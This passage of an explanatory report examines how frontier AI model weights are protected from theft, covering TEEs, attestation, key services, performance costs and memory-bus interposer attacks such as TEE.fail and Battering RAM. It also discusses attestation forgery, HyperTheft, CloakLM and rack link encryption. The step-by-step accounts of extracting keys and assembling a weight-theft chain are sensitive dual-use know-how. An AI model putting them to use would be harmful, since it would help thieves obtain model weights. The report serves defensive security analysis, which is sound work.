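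The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to make attacks on TEEs no longer "economically or logically viable", but doesn't claim that TEEs are unbreakable. The protection this gives depends on the value of the data. An attack costing $1 million makes little sense against most companies' records, but it would be cheap next to what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Until TEEs can withstand physical attack, as RAND's SL4 requires, the model's owner depends on the data centre's guards, cameras and inspections. The provider usually runs these, so they offer little protection if its managers order the theft.

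### Attacks that leave the hardware alone

Attestation proves that a server is running the approved program, but not that the program is free of malicious code. The loader has to read the weights and send out answers, so a malicious version could hide pieces of the weights in its output. An accidental bug can be just as damaging if it lets an attacker run code inside the TEE by sending a specially written input. Nvidia explicitly excludes application vulnerabilities from what its reference design protects against.

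Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the loader small, removing unnecessary outside code and letting every party audit the source. *OpenPcc* adds tamper-proof software logs, which should make it harder to run a special version of the software without leaving a record. Anthropic has also considered limiting how much data can leave a server that holds readable weights. This would slow a theft even if the auditors missed something.

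Harmless source code can still produce a malicious program if an attacker has taken over the machine that builds it. The owner would then add that program's measurements to the approved list, and every later check would succeed. Researchers showed at the 2016 Black Hat security conference that developers were downloading tools for building Intel TEEs over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced the tools with infected ones. Anthropic's build server is an obvious target because whoever controls it may be able to get unreviewed code signed.

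The best defence is a reproducible build, in which compiling the same source always produces identical files. Independent parties can then compile the source themselves and compare the result with the published file. This works only if every stage is reproducible, including packaging the program for the TEE. Otherwise, they have to analyse the finished program and compare it with the source, which is harder.

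The key service may be an even easier target. One run by the cloud company is the most convenient choice because it often supports TEEs already. But a thief who takes over the owner's administrator account could give themselves permission to decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. The cloud company runs the service, so it could also bypass its access rules.

An owner can run the key service on its own machine, but then it has to protect the keys and check attestations correctly, which are both difficult to engineer. A third option is to put the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the operator may have to keep one running constantly to avoid losing the key.

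If the owner replaces a flawed loader but forgets to remove the old version from the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This would cause little inconvenience for a model that runs for weeks between restarts. The owner should also log every decryption, since an unexpected request may be the only sign of a theft.

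### What the protection costs

Confidential computing barely affects the calculations inside a GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the performance of a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs when the protection was on and when it was off. The delay came mostly from communication. Sending the GPU one piece of work took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without.

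In one test, the serving software handed over about 185 pieces of work for each step, and each step produced one token per request. The expected delay per step was therefore

185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds.

The measured delay of 2.28 milliseconds lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds and cut throughput by a third. Larger batches spread this fixed delay over more requests. Engineers can also bundle a whole step into one submission, which reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times in a synthetic test.

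The other main slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, which reduced bandwidth by about 10 to 18 per cent. The effect is largest when GPUs constantly exchange results, as in training, which lost 10 to 13 per cent of its speed on eight GPUs. For running trained models, Asad and Grunseid put the overall loss at 1 to 3 per cent with well-tuned software and 30 to 40 per cent with some standard configurations.

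Loading the weights also takes longer. In one measurement, data moved from the host to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. At those speeds, 150 gigabytes of weights would take 43 seconds to load instead of 3, but this delay occurs only when the model starts.

Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of the unprotected speed. Its own results for the newer B300 show throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, and only two of the 14 reach 98 per cent of the unprotected speed. The losses were generally smaller with long prompts.

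The older H100 did worse. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), three Mozilla researchers, ran two models on a single GPU at Google Cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Confidential computing cut throughput by 15.0 per cent for the smaller model and 17.5 per cent for the larger one. (They report 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide by the protected speed instead of the normal one.) The wait for the first token grew by 22 and 28 per cent, but this is a poor guide to normal use because most of the wait was probably time in a queue. They sent the smaller model ten requests a second, and in another of their tests the server completed only about 1.5 a second.

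At a 3 per cent loss, an operator with 1,000 GPUs would need about 31 more to do the same work, and at 17.5 per cent about 212 more. The gap between the studies could come from newer chips, better-tuned software or both. Nvidia sells the hardware. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably also benefits from a low figure.

None of the three benchmarks tested whether the protection works. Wang and colleagues ran theirs with Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the machine, turned off. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of attestation, though Nvidia says it typically happens once at startup and doesn't slow individual requests.

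### Deployment in 2025 and 2026

Before the 2025 design, OpenAI had already proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach a verified GPU, The Decoder reported. Nvidia's hardware has since moved in this direction. VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, as the first platform to extend confidential computing across an entire rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

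Other chips have lagged behind. Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing when elsiejang1 surveyed the field after November 2025 in the newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so they can target the least protected of these systems.

Companies have mainly offered confidential inference as a way to protect users' data. Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted, which is designed to hide prompts and responses from the company operating the servers. Apple, Google and Meta run comparable systems for user privacy, according to the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Such systems can also protect model weights if the owner encrypts the weights so that only the TEE can read them. A thief would then have to break the same defences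 that protect the prompts.

Anthropic called its work an early sketch in June 2025 and did not commit to a date for using the design. In February 2026 it listed a study of confidential computing throughout model development as a possible long-term security project, but by April it had chosen two other projects, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). One was a prototype of a highly isolated working environment. The other was a way to check that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which helps against tampering but not against theft.

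In October, Anthropic reported progress on both and said it planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on physical security in the prototype. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) does not list confidential inference as a headline goal, although the company withholds parts of it from the public. These documents don't show how much of the 2025 design now protects Claude, Anthropic's main model.

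The October update also added goals for the physical security of data centres, because Anthropic is expanding its own. The company could vet and supervise the technicians in its own data centres, which it can't do at a cloud provider's site. It would also take over the provider's responsibility for the locks, hardware and staff.

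## The TEE.fail attack on server memory

Confidential inference fails if an attacker extracts the key that signs a server's attestations. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix presented TEE.fail, an attack that recovers such a key from servers with recent Intel processors. Their interposer cost less than $1,000 to build from off-the-shelf equipment, according to The Hacker News (2025). They exploited the fact that the server's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so they didn't have to break the cipher.

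### Why repeated data shows through the encryption

A processor reads and writes small blocks of memory in no fixed order, so it has to be able to decrypt each block on its own. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, explain that the main server TEEs do this with deterministic encryption. These include AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX and the server version of Intel's SGX. To encrypt a value v at address a, the hardware computes a mask m from the address and then the ciphertext c:

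m = T(a)

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m

T is the function that produces the mask, P is encryption with a secret key, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. The mask makes the same value encrypt differently at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so the same value at the same address always produces the same c.

The hardware could avoid this by mixing in a counter that goes up with every write. It would then have to store a counter for every block and fetch it whenever it reads the block, which takes space and time. If each 64-byte block needed an 8-byte counter, 1 terabyte of memory would need another 125 gigabytes for the counters. The older version of SGX for personal computers did not use deterministic encryption, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, and few useful language models would fit into that. According to *Poster*, a short account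 of TEE.fail by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel switched to deterministic encryption to raise the limit to 1 terabyte.

Repeated ciphertexts can reveal a secret even if the cipher is perfect. Suppose a program in a TEE holds the secret 10011011 and processes it two bits at a time. It first writes the four possible pairs (00, 01, 10 and 11) to one memory address and then writes each pair of the secret to the same address. The program's code is public, so an observer knows the order of the writes but sees only ciphertexts, shortened here to two characters.

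| Write | What the program writes | Ciphertext | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | e1 | e1 means 00 |
| 2 | 01 | 3a | 3a means 01 |
| 3 | 10 | 7f | 7f means 10 |
| 4 | 11 | c2 | c2 means 11 |
| 5 | First pair of the secret | 7f | 10 |
| 6 | Second pair | 3a | 01 |
| 7 | Third pair | 7f | 10 |
| 8 | Fourth pair | c2 | 11 |

The observer now has the whole secret. With a counter in the encryption, all eight ciphertexts would have looked unrelated.

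This method works only on data with few possible values. A 16-byte block of random data has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many for a table. Digital signatures are vulnerable because common signing algorithms split the secret key into small pieces. For each piece, the program fetches one result from a short list prepared in advance. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertexts of the list and matched each fetched result to an entry, which gave them that piece of the key. They recovered Intel's attestation key after watching only one signing operation.

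### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Several years earlier, researchers had tapped the memory bus, the wires between a processor and its memory. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues used the unencrypted addresses crossing the bus to work out how a protected program was using its memory. That set-up cost about $170,000, according to Chuang and colleagues, so companies that relied on TEEs could argue that such attacks required a well-equipped laboratory.

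Other attacks used repeated ciphertexts without physical access to the hardware. Deng, Li and colleagues explain in *CipherH* that an attacker can read the encrypted memory through software or physically. On AMD servers, a malicious hypervisor could do it through software. AMD responded with ciphertext hiding, a feature of its Zen 5 server processors that keeps the hypervisor from seeing the encrypted data. But the data still crosses the memory bus, where an interposer can record it.

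Two teams published much cheaper physical attacks on 30 September 2025. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, is a passive attack, in which the interposer only records the signals passing through it. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is an active attack. Its interposer alters the signals so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker reach protected data through the wrong address. KU Leuven says the device cost less than 50 euros. TU Graz's talk abstract *Past the Perimeter* (2026) explains that Battering RAM gets around the software fixes Intel and AMD had released for an earlier attack by the same team, because it changes the addresses while the server is running.

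TEE.fail followed on 28 October and extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the newer generation of server memory.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Method | Passive | Active | Passive |
| Affected processors | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon; AMD servers | 4th- and 5th-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 |
| Reported cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
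| What the attacker obtained | An SGX signing key | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

The list of Intel processors comes from Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues ran their own tests on 5th-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 machines. The Intel machine had the status "UpToDate", which means it had all of Intel's security updates and would pass a customer's checks as fully trusted. On the AMD machine, they extracted keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Its signing code takes the same time whatever the key is, which defends against attackers who measure timing but doesn't hide repeated ciphertexts.

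*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay from around spring 2026, puts the time needed for WireTap at under 45 minutes and for TEE.fail at about 15. Its author works for Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. Besides brief access to the rack, TEE.fail required control of the operating system. Its interposer could observe only part of the server's memory, so the researchers used the operating system to steer the secret data into that part and to control when the protected program ran. A technician in a cloud data centre would therefore need administrator rights or an accomplice who had them. Somebody who owns the server has both physical access and administrator rights from the start.

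### From a signing key to a model's weights

A model thief may not need to enter the data centre where the model runs. The thief can buy an affected Intel server, extract its signing key at home and use the key to sign statements about an ordinary computer. Intel has certified the key as genuine, so the usual signature check succeeds. According to the Ritual employee's essay, the researchers forged a statement with nonsensical software measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level.

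For an AI model, the key service would probably also require a statement from the GPU. The researchers did not extract Nvidia's signing key, and they didn't need to. Nvidia's statement confirmed that a GPU was genuine and in its protected mode, but did not tie the GPU to a particular virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues could therefore take a genuine statement from a GPU in another computer and present it as their own. Requiring a freshly signed statement wouldn't necessarily stop this, because the thief could forward the request to the other computer.

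They tested the combination on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running applications in Intel TEEs. They passed Nvidia's attestation while running two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection. A user who checked the statements before typing a prompt would have believed the machine was protected.

Nobody has reported using this method to steal a developer's weights. The nearest precedent is in WireTap, which used a forged statement to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its transactions private, and received a secret seed that the network's members share. A key service for model weights releases a data key on much the same basis.

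| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Recover an attestation key from an up-to-date Intel server | Demonstrated with TEE.fail |
| Sign a false statement that passes Intel's check | Demonstrated with TEE.fail |
| Present a genuine GPU statement from another computer | Demonstrated with TEE.fail |
| Obtain a secret from a system that trusts a forged statement | Demonstrated with WireTap on a blockchain test network |
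| Obtain the data key for a developer's model | Inference |
| Decrypt a stolen copy of the weights | Inference; requires the encrypted file as well |

The inference is strong for a key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor and any genuine Nvidia GPU, because the thief can put their own public key in the forged statement. The attack should fail if the service accepts only processors on a fixed list. It should also fail if the service encrypts the data key for the GPU alone, because only the distant GPU that supplied the borrowed statement could then decrypt the reply.

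An owner can't solve the problem just by guarding the attestation key better. Chuang and colleagues also obtained Secret Network's master key without forging anything, by reading a private key from the protected program that used it. A thief with physical access to the right server could presumably take a model's data key in the same way if the main processor handles that key, though the researchers did not try this.

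### HyperTheft and the weights themselves

Yuan and colleagues had already used ciphertext patterns to attack neural networks in 2024. Their attack, HyperTheft, tries to reconstruct a working model without the encryption keys, using only repeats in the ciphertext.

A simple table can't recover the model's weights. The weights are already in memory when the model starts to run, so the repeats come from a small share of its intermediate results, which depend on the weights only indirectly. The recovered weights would also have to be almost perfect. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which one to five wrong weights out of about 10 million were enough to ruin a model.

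They therefore looked for different weights that would do the same job. They trained small models on tasks similar to the victim's and recorded the memory writes as these models ran. They noted a 1 when two consecutive writes to an address produced the same ciphertext, and a 0 when they didn't. They then trained another neural network to turn these strings of ones and zeros into weights for a stand-in model. The training took seven and a half hours (30 rounds of 15 minutes) on one consumer GPU.

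To attack a new model, they recorded the pattern from a run and gave it to this network. They needed to know only the kind of input, such as chest X-rays, and whether the model sorted inputs into categories or predicted a number. The attack required one run for a model with two categories and at least ten runs for a model with ten.

The stand-ins for two chest X-ray models were right 83 to 89 per cent of the time, and the originals 90 to 95 per cent. Sorting photographs into ten categories was harder, and the simplest stand-in was right only 68 to 73 per cent of the time. When Yuan and colleagues generated 21 versions from the same recordings and combined their answers by vote, accuracy rose to 91 to 94 per cent, about as accurate as the original.

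Most of these experiments did not record a real TEE. Yuan and colleagues simulated their preferred recording tool for the models they attacked in full, because it was incompatible with AMD's current firmware. They say the results remained good even when the simulation missed 63 of every 64 writes. For their largest model, a vision transformer, they used a different tool and recovered only one type of layer, because they considered the whole model too big to run in a TEE.

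HyperTheft is good evidence that ciphertext patterns contain information about weights, but weak evidence that anyone could steal a large language model this way. The models it attacked were small, most of them sorted images into two or ten categories, and their calculations passed through the main processor's memory. A large language model's calculations mostly use the accelerator's own memory, which an interposer on the server's memory bus can't read. A thief who wants such a model would do better to target the keys.

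### Intel, AMD and the meaning of "protected from the operator"

Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks of this kind are outside what their products are meant to stop, though neither disputes that the attacks work. In its notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel says its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers and no protection if they alter data or put old data back. It says it published these limits in 2021. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security vulnerability. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

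Chuang and colleagues agree that server TEEs leave physical security to the data centre operator, but object that many customers buy TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. One of their examples is BuilderNet, a service that assembles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. With a forged statement, a dishonest BuilderNet operator could extract its secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users, who would not detect it.

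The KU Leuven researchers raise the same problem for ordinary cloud computing. They say an attacker might reach a server's motherboard through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance. A customer told that a TEE keeps data secret from the cloud provider will reasonably assume that this includes the provider's technicians. Intel and AMD state in their technical documents that it does not, but a buyer has to know where to find this.

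Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, thinks customers should expect less. In a comment quoted in the Ritual employee's essay, she says it is a mistake to treat the cloud company as an attacker that the hardware can keep out. She thinks the main benefit is making it technically impractical for anyone to force the company to hand over a customer's data. That may be enough for a bank that already trusts its cloud provider, but it is less reassuring to the owner of a frontier model.

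### Changing the encryption

The most direct remedy is randomised encryption, in which a changing value, such as a counter, makes the same data encrypt differently each time. It would stop the table-building in WireTap and TEE.fail, but only on future processors. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing ones by updating their microcode, or low-level instructions. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future, and say that combining strong encryption with a terabyte of memory needs more research. To get this protection, an operator would eventually have to replace its servers and accept less usable memory and lower speed.

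Randomised encryption also leaves the addresses visible. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack that recovers a network's weights and biases from an SGX enclave by tracking which parts of memory the program uses, without needing repeated ciphertexts. Programmers can hide this pattern by rewriting the sensitive parts of the program to do the same reads and writes whatever the data, but the extra work slows the program down. They can also hide repeated ciphertexts on existing processors by mixing random data into a secret before storing it, but they would have to do this everywhere a secret reaches memory.

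Integrity and freshness checks help against active attacks. An integrity check detects changed data, and a freshness check detects genuine but outdated data that an attacker has put back. Intel offers an optional integrity mode on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, and says it gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode would not stop a passive interposer, which reads data without changing it. Full freshness checks have the same difficulty as randomised encryption, since the processor must keep track of the latest version of every block. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM team said no software or firmware update could stop its attack on existing systems.

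### Checking which machine has signed

A key service can reduce the risk without waiting for new processors. One way is to bind the GPU to the virtual machine that uses it. The GPU would include the virtual machine's identity in its signed statement, and the service would reject the GPU's and the virtual machine's statements if they didn't match. This would prevent a thief from using a statement from an unrelated computer, though Nvidia, the processor makers and the key services would have to agree on how to do it.

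Binding alone would not stop a thief with a stolen Intel key, who could connect a real GPU to an unprotected server and falsely claim that the server was a TEE. The two statements would then match, and the thief could copy any readable weights that passed through the main processor. The stricter arrangement, in which only the GPU can obtain the data key, protects the owner better.

Another approach is to accept only processors on a list of those in known places. Each attestation key belongs to one processor, which the key's certificate identifies, so a thief's own server would be rejected even if its signature were valid. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and several blockchain projects were already introducing them. A company that runs its model in a few rented data centres should find this easier than an open blockchain does, because it can ask the provider which processors will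 be used. It would have to update the list whenever the provider replaced a server, and the provider would have to share details that cloud companies don't always disclose. The list also fails if someone extracts the key from an approved server.

Cloud companies could instead sign a statement that a processor is in their data centre. The Ritual employee's essay compares what the three largest offered in spring 2026:

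- Microsoft's Azure signed such a statement, but the processor's own attestation covered a layer of Microsoft software, and customers could not verify that the running version matched the published source code.
- Google Cloud did not sign one for ordinary virtual machines with Intel or AMD TEEs. Google's firmware was public, so someone could run it at home and produce a statement that looked as if it came from Google. Google did sign statements for a separate service, Confidential Space, which runs only packaged applications.
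- Amazon's Nitro signed the location and the software together, which made checking simple. But Nitro does not encrypt memory in the way Intel's and AMD's TEEs do, so it offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access.

Intel has also specified a common format, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that any data-centre operator could use to sign endorsements for its processors. If someone compromised a processor, the operator could reset it, giving it a new identity and invalidating the old endorsement. By spring 2026 Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and companies had little reason to build a temporary system while they waited. AMD had announced no equivalent. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie Intel's statements to Google's machines, and might finish by the end of June.

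A separate project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to check that a processor is in a particular provider's building. This works even if the provider won't sign anything, but someone has to verify every processor, which would be slow and expensive for a large fleet. The project also planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but neither was in use when the essay appeared.

All of these location checks require the customer to trust the operator or the people who inspected its site. They keep out a thief with a server in a garage, but they can't show whether a technician has since opened an approved machine. They also don't help if a government secretly orders the operator to cooperate, which the essay treats as a serious risk. The model's owner can spread its servers over several countries to avoid depending on one government, but each extra site also holds another copy of the weights.

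The racks themselves therefore need locks, cameras and inspections, which take staff time and slow repairs. The KU Leuven researchers warn that Battering RAM leaves no trace, so an operator can't rely on finding evidence in the software logs afterwards. The Ritual employee argues in the essay that interposer attacks are hard to hide, because someone has to bring in the equipment, install it on a working server and extract the data. They can both be right, because even a conspicuous attack can go unnoticed if nobody is watching the server. A camera or a second person at the rack offers the best chance of catching the interposer while it is still attached.

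## Weights in transit between chips

A large model runs on many accelerators, so its data also travels over the links between chips. Models are split up mainly to fit in memory. Each GPU in Nvidia's Rubin generation holds up to 288 gigabytes, according to Nvidia's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, so a terabyte of weights needs at least four GPUs. It usually needs more, because the GPUs also store intermediate results for every request. Splitting a model also makes it faster. A Rubin GPU reads its memory at up to 22 terabytes a second, so one GPU would take about 45 milliseconds to read a terabyte of weights, even if it had room for them. If 72 GPUs each read their own share, it takes about 0.6 milliseconds.

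Operators can give each GPU a slice of every layer, in which case the GPUs constantly add up their partial results. Some models contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and operators can put these on different GPUs and send each token to the few experts that process it. Either way, different data crosses each kind of link:

- The host link, usually PCIe, carries all the weights when the service starts. After that it carries mostly requests, answers and commands.
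- The accelerator fabric, such as NVLink, carries mostly intermediate results.
- The network between racks carries intermediate results and sometimes parts of the model.

Someone who taps the host link at startup can record the weights. A tap on the fabric mostly captures numbers computed from the weights. If a layer only computed y = Wx, where x is a list of n numbers and W is the weight matrix, an observer who saw n linearly independent inputs and their outputs could solve for W. But the fabric usually carries results that have passed through several operations, which makes solving for W much harder.

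### CloakLM's three attackers

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM for a developer that rents GPUs. The developer trusts the server's operating system, hypervisor and drivers, but not the surrounding hardware or the other machines in the data centre. Jain and colleagues consider three attackers.

Another tenant or host might reach the GPU's memory over a shared management network or through a modified driver. Jain and colleagues overstate the findings of *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), by Zhang, Allen and colleagues, when they cite it as proof that an outside host can copy GPU memory at high speed. Zhang and colleagues built a fast memory copier as a research tool, but they did it by modifying the driver of the machine that controlled the GPU, and CloakLM assumes that nobody has tampered with that driver. Their attack instead used a covert channel, in which a program on the victim's side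 secretly signals to another tenant of the same GPU. It reached 31 kilobits a second, so copying a terabyte would take about eight years. *GPUBreach*, which copied weights out of a shared GPU, is better evidence for this threat.

A malicious GPU on the same fabric might read another GPU's memory or intercept its traffic. Jain and colleagues did not test this attack. *NVBleed* (2025) found that timing on NVLink leaks information, but timing attacks generally reveal coarse properties such as a model's size rather than its weights.

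A person with physical access can put an interposer on the PCIe link or attach probes to the accelerator's memory. The interposer records packets that contain the data and its destination physical addresses. *Hermes Attack* (2020) used this method to steal neural networks on three Nvidia GPU platforms, and the stolen copies were as accurate as the originals. The researchers had to reverse-engineer the traffic, pick out the relevant packets and put them in the right order.

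### How the layout gives the model away

All three attackers have to find each tensor (a block of numbers, such as one layer's weight matrix) in the raw bytes. This is easy because PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models, lay out the weights in a regular way.

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, at two bytes each, fills a block of 16 neighbouring 2-megabyte memory pages. A language model repeats the same kind of layer dozens of times, so the sequence of block sizes repeats too. An observer can count the repeats to find the number of layers and see where each one starts. In an example from Jain and colleagues, five layers began at addresses exactly 48 units apart.

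### How CloakLM shuffles the weights

CloakLM removes this regularity with about 300 lines of code added to PyTorch and vLLM:

1. Before loading anything, the server takes a random seed from its operating system and uses it to compute a random order.
2. It sends the layers to the GPU in that order, so neighbouring addresses no longer mean neighbouring layers.
3. It scatters each tensor's pages across the GPU's memory. The model still works because programs use virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical ones. The program still sees an unbroken tensor.
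4. It can scatter the pages again while the model runs.
5. It fills the idle capacity of the PCIe link with meaningless reads and writes. This adds noise and slows down anyone copying memory over the link.

The attacker lacks the random order and the map from virtual to physical addresses. CloakLM relies on the trusted server to keep both secret. CloakLM doesn't change the weights themselves.

| Measure | Normal layout | With CloakLM |
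|---|---|---|
| Memory ranges with neighbouring physical pages, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 91% | 2% |
| Same measure, Qwen 3 (14 billion parameters) | 96% | 2% |
| Amount rebuilt from a memory copy in about eight hours | 11 GB | Not even 64 MB |
| Accuracy of a small classifier rebuilt from PCIe traffic | About 90% | About 50%, no better than chance |
| Time to copy 48 GB over PCIe | 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |
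| Extra loading time from filling the link, 8 to 30 billion parameters | None | 9 to 36 seconds |
| Extra memory | None | None |

Jain and colleagues made the memory test easier for the attacker by providing the model's architecture and a correct input and output to check guesses against. The PCIe result is weaker evidence because, without an interposer, they recorded the transfers in software and simulated the traffic. Their target was also a small network that sorted inputs into two categories. All the tests ran on L40S GPUs, with at most two serving a model.

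They measured no slowdown between shuffles. Each shuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and they call the delay negligible if the server reshuffles once every 1,000 steps. The share of time lost depends on how long a step takes. At 20 milliseconds a step, it would be about 7 per cent. A single shuffle at startup avoids the repeated pauses and still protects against someone who copies the memory only once.

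### What a patient attacker could still learn

Jain and colleagues want rebuilding a stolen model to take as much effort as training one from scratch. Their test falls far short of establishing that, because it shows only that a particular method failed within eight hours. A thief hoping to avoid $78 million in training costs could wait much longer. The researchers also tested attacks designed for the normal layout, but an attacker who knew about CloakLM would probably try something else.

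Guessing the whole order at once is infeasible, because even 64 megabytes fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways (32 factorial). But the weights on each page are still readable, and their values contain clues. *GPUBreach* calculated the mean, spread and share of zeros for each layer of several language models. These statistics matched fine-tuned models to their original models, with similarity scores above 0.99 out of 1.

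This is a serious weakness for a company that has fine-tuned a public model, because a thief could compare each scrambled page with every page of the public original. A 16-gigabyte model has about 8,000 pages, so this would take about 64 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. The maker of an entirely private model is safer because the thief has no original to compare. The thief might still find pages that belong together from patterns in their values, but this would be much harder, and nobody appears to have tried it against CloakLM.

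Repeated observations also help an attacker, because the weights don't change while the model is in service. Suppose the attacker can copy a random half of the pages each time. After ten rounds, they would have missed only about one page in 1,000. Reshuffling the pages could even help them, since it moves pages from places they can't read to places they can, and they can recognise the pages they already have by their contents.

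The biggest problem may be the page tables, which a GPU uses to translate virtual addresses into physical ones. Zhang and colleagues found these tables in the GPU's own memory on Nvidia's Turing and Ampere generations, which are older than the L40S. They extracted all of the tables from a copy of that memory and could then translate any virtual address. If the L40S stores its tables in the same way, anyone who copies the whole memory can use them to reassemble the scattered pages, though they would still have to work out the order of the layers. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read the page tables, but they do aim to protect against a full memory copy.

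CloakLM therefore protects best against someone with a brief or partial view, such as a technician who records one startup. It offers little protection against a cloud administrator who controls the hypervisor, since the design trusts the hypervisor. Filling the PCIe link with traffic adds little protection by itself, because eight minutes is not long for a thief, and an interposer that records the weights as they load needs no spare capacity on the link.

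### Encrypting the links across a rack

Encryption hides both the values and the layout of the weights. Without the key, someone who records an encrypted link a thousand times should learn only when data moved and how much. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts the direct connections between CPUs and GPUs, the NVLink connections between GPUs, and the PCIe connections to other devices. Its Vera CPU supports confidential computing, which the Grace CPU in Nvidia's previous racks did not.

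Nvidia also offers Confidential Bare-Metal, in which an AI developer runs and verifies the rack and doesn't have to trust the company that owns the building. The developer still has to trust Nvidia's hardware, including the NVLink switches. These switches can add up partial results for the GPUs, and they presumably have to decrypt the numbers to do it.

The protected area ends at the rack. Nvidia's network cards can encrypt traffic between racks using separate protocols, but the owner of a model that spans several racks needs to check that the operator has turned this encryption on. Jain and colleagues add that one machine without confidential computing breaks the protection of the whole group of machines.

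| What the attacker observes | CloakLM | Vera Rubin link encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Host link while the model loads | Readable weights in a random order | Encrypted data; timing and sizes |
| Fabric between GPUs | Readable intermediate results | Encrypted data; timing and sizes |
| Network between racks | Readable unless encrypted separately | Readable unless encrypted separately |
| Full copy of GPU memory | Readable weights on scattered pages | Probably readable weights, if the attacker gets past the access controls |

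*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) examined what an observer can still see when Nvidia's encryption is on. Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested a single H100, which is two generations older than Rubin. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret at startup and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Messages between the driver and the GPU had encrypted contents but some unencrypted labels. Someone who controlled the host could find the message queues in memory, see which message was active and sometimes infer what type of command it contained.

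They also timed 4,394 small transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. None of this reveals weights, but an attacker can follow some of what the GPU is doing and could make it repeat or skip commands by altering the labels. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the labels too and making the timing constant or noisy. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

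AMD's competing rack, Helios, has 31 terabytes of accelerator memory, about 50% more than the 20.7 terabytes in Nvidia's. VentureBeat contrasts Nvidia's confidential computing in every component with AMD's preference for open standards, developed through the Ultra Accelerator Link and Ultra Ethernet groups. An open standard can include encryption, so this contrast alone is no reason to think Helios protects weights less well. A buyer would need to know which of Helios's links are encrypted, who holds the keys and whether the rack can attest to all of its parts.

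### Inside the chip package

VentureBeat also writes that Rubin "encrypts every bus", which is probably too broad. Nvidia says Rubin protects GPU memory, but it lists encryption only for links. The weights are therefore probably still unencrypted inside the package and protected by access controls, as in earlier generations. Link encryption also doesn't stop attacks that use interposers on the CPU's memory, as in TEE.fail.

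Gu and colleagues say that Nvidia's confidential computing isn't meant to stop an attacker from opening the chip package to probe its memory. The connections are dense and lie under several protective layers, so the attacker is quite likely to destroy the chip. Spreading the model across many chips makes the attack harder. If 72 GPUs share a terabyte of weights equally, each holds only about 14 gigabytes, and the attacker has to extract all 72 parts. But those parts can come from different racks if the operator runs identical copies of the model. A well-funded state might consider the attack worth attempting, and the SL5 Standard calls for tamper protection on accelerators.

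## Extracting models from edge chips by electromagnetic measurement

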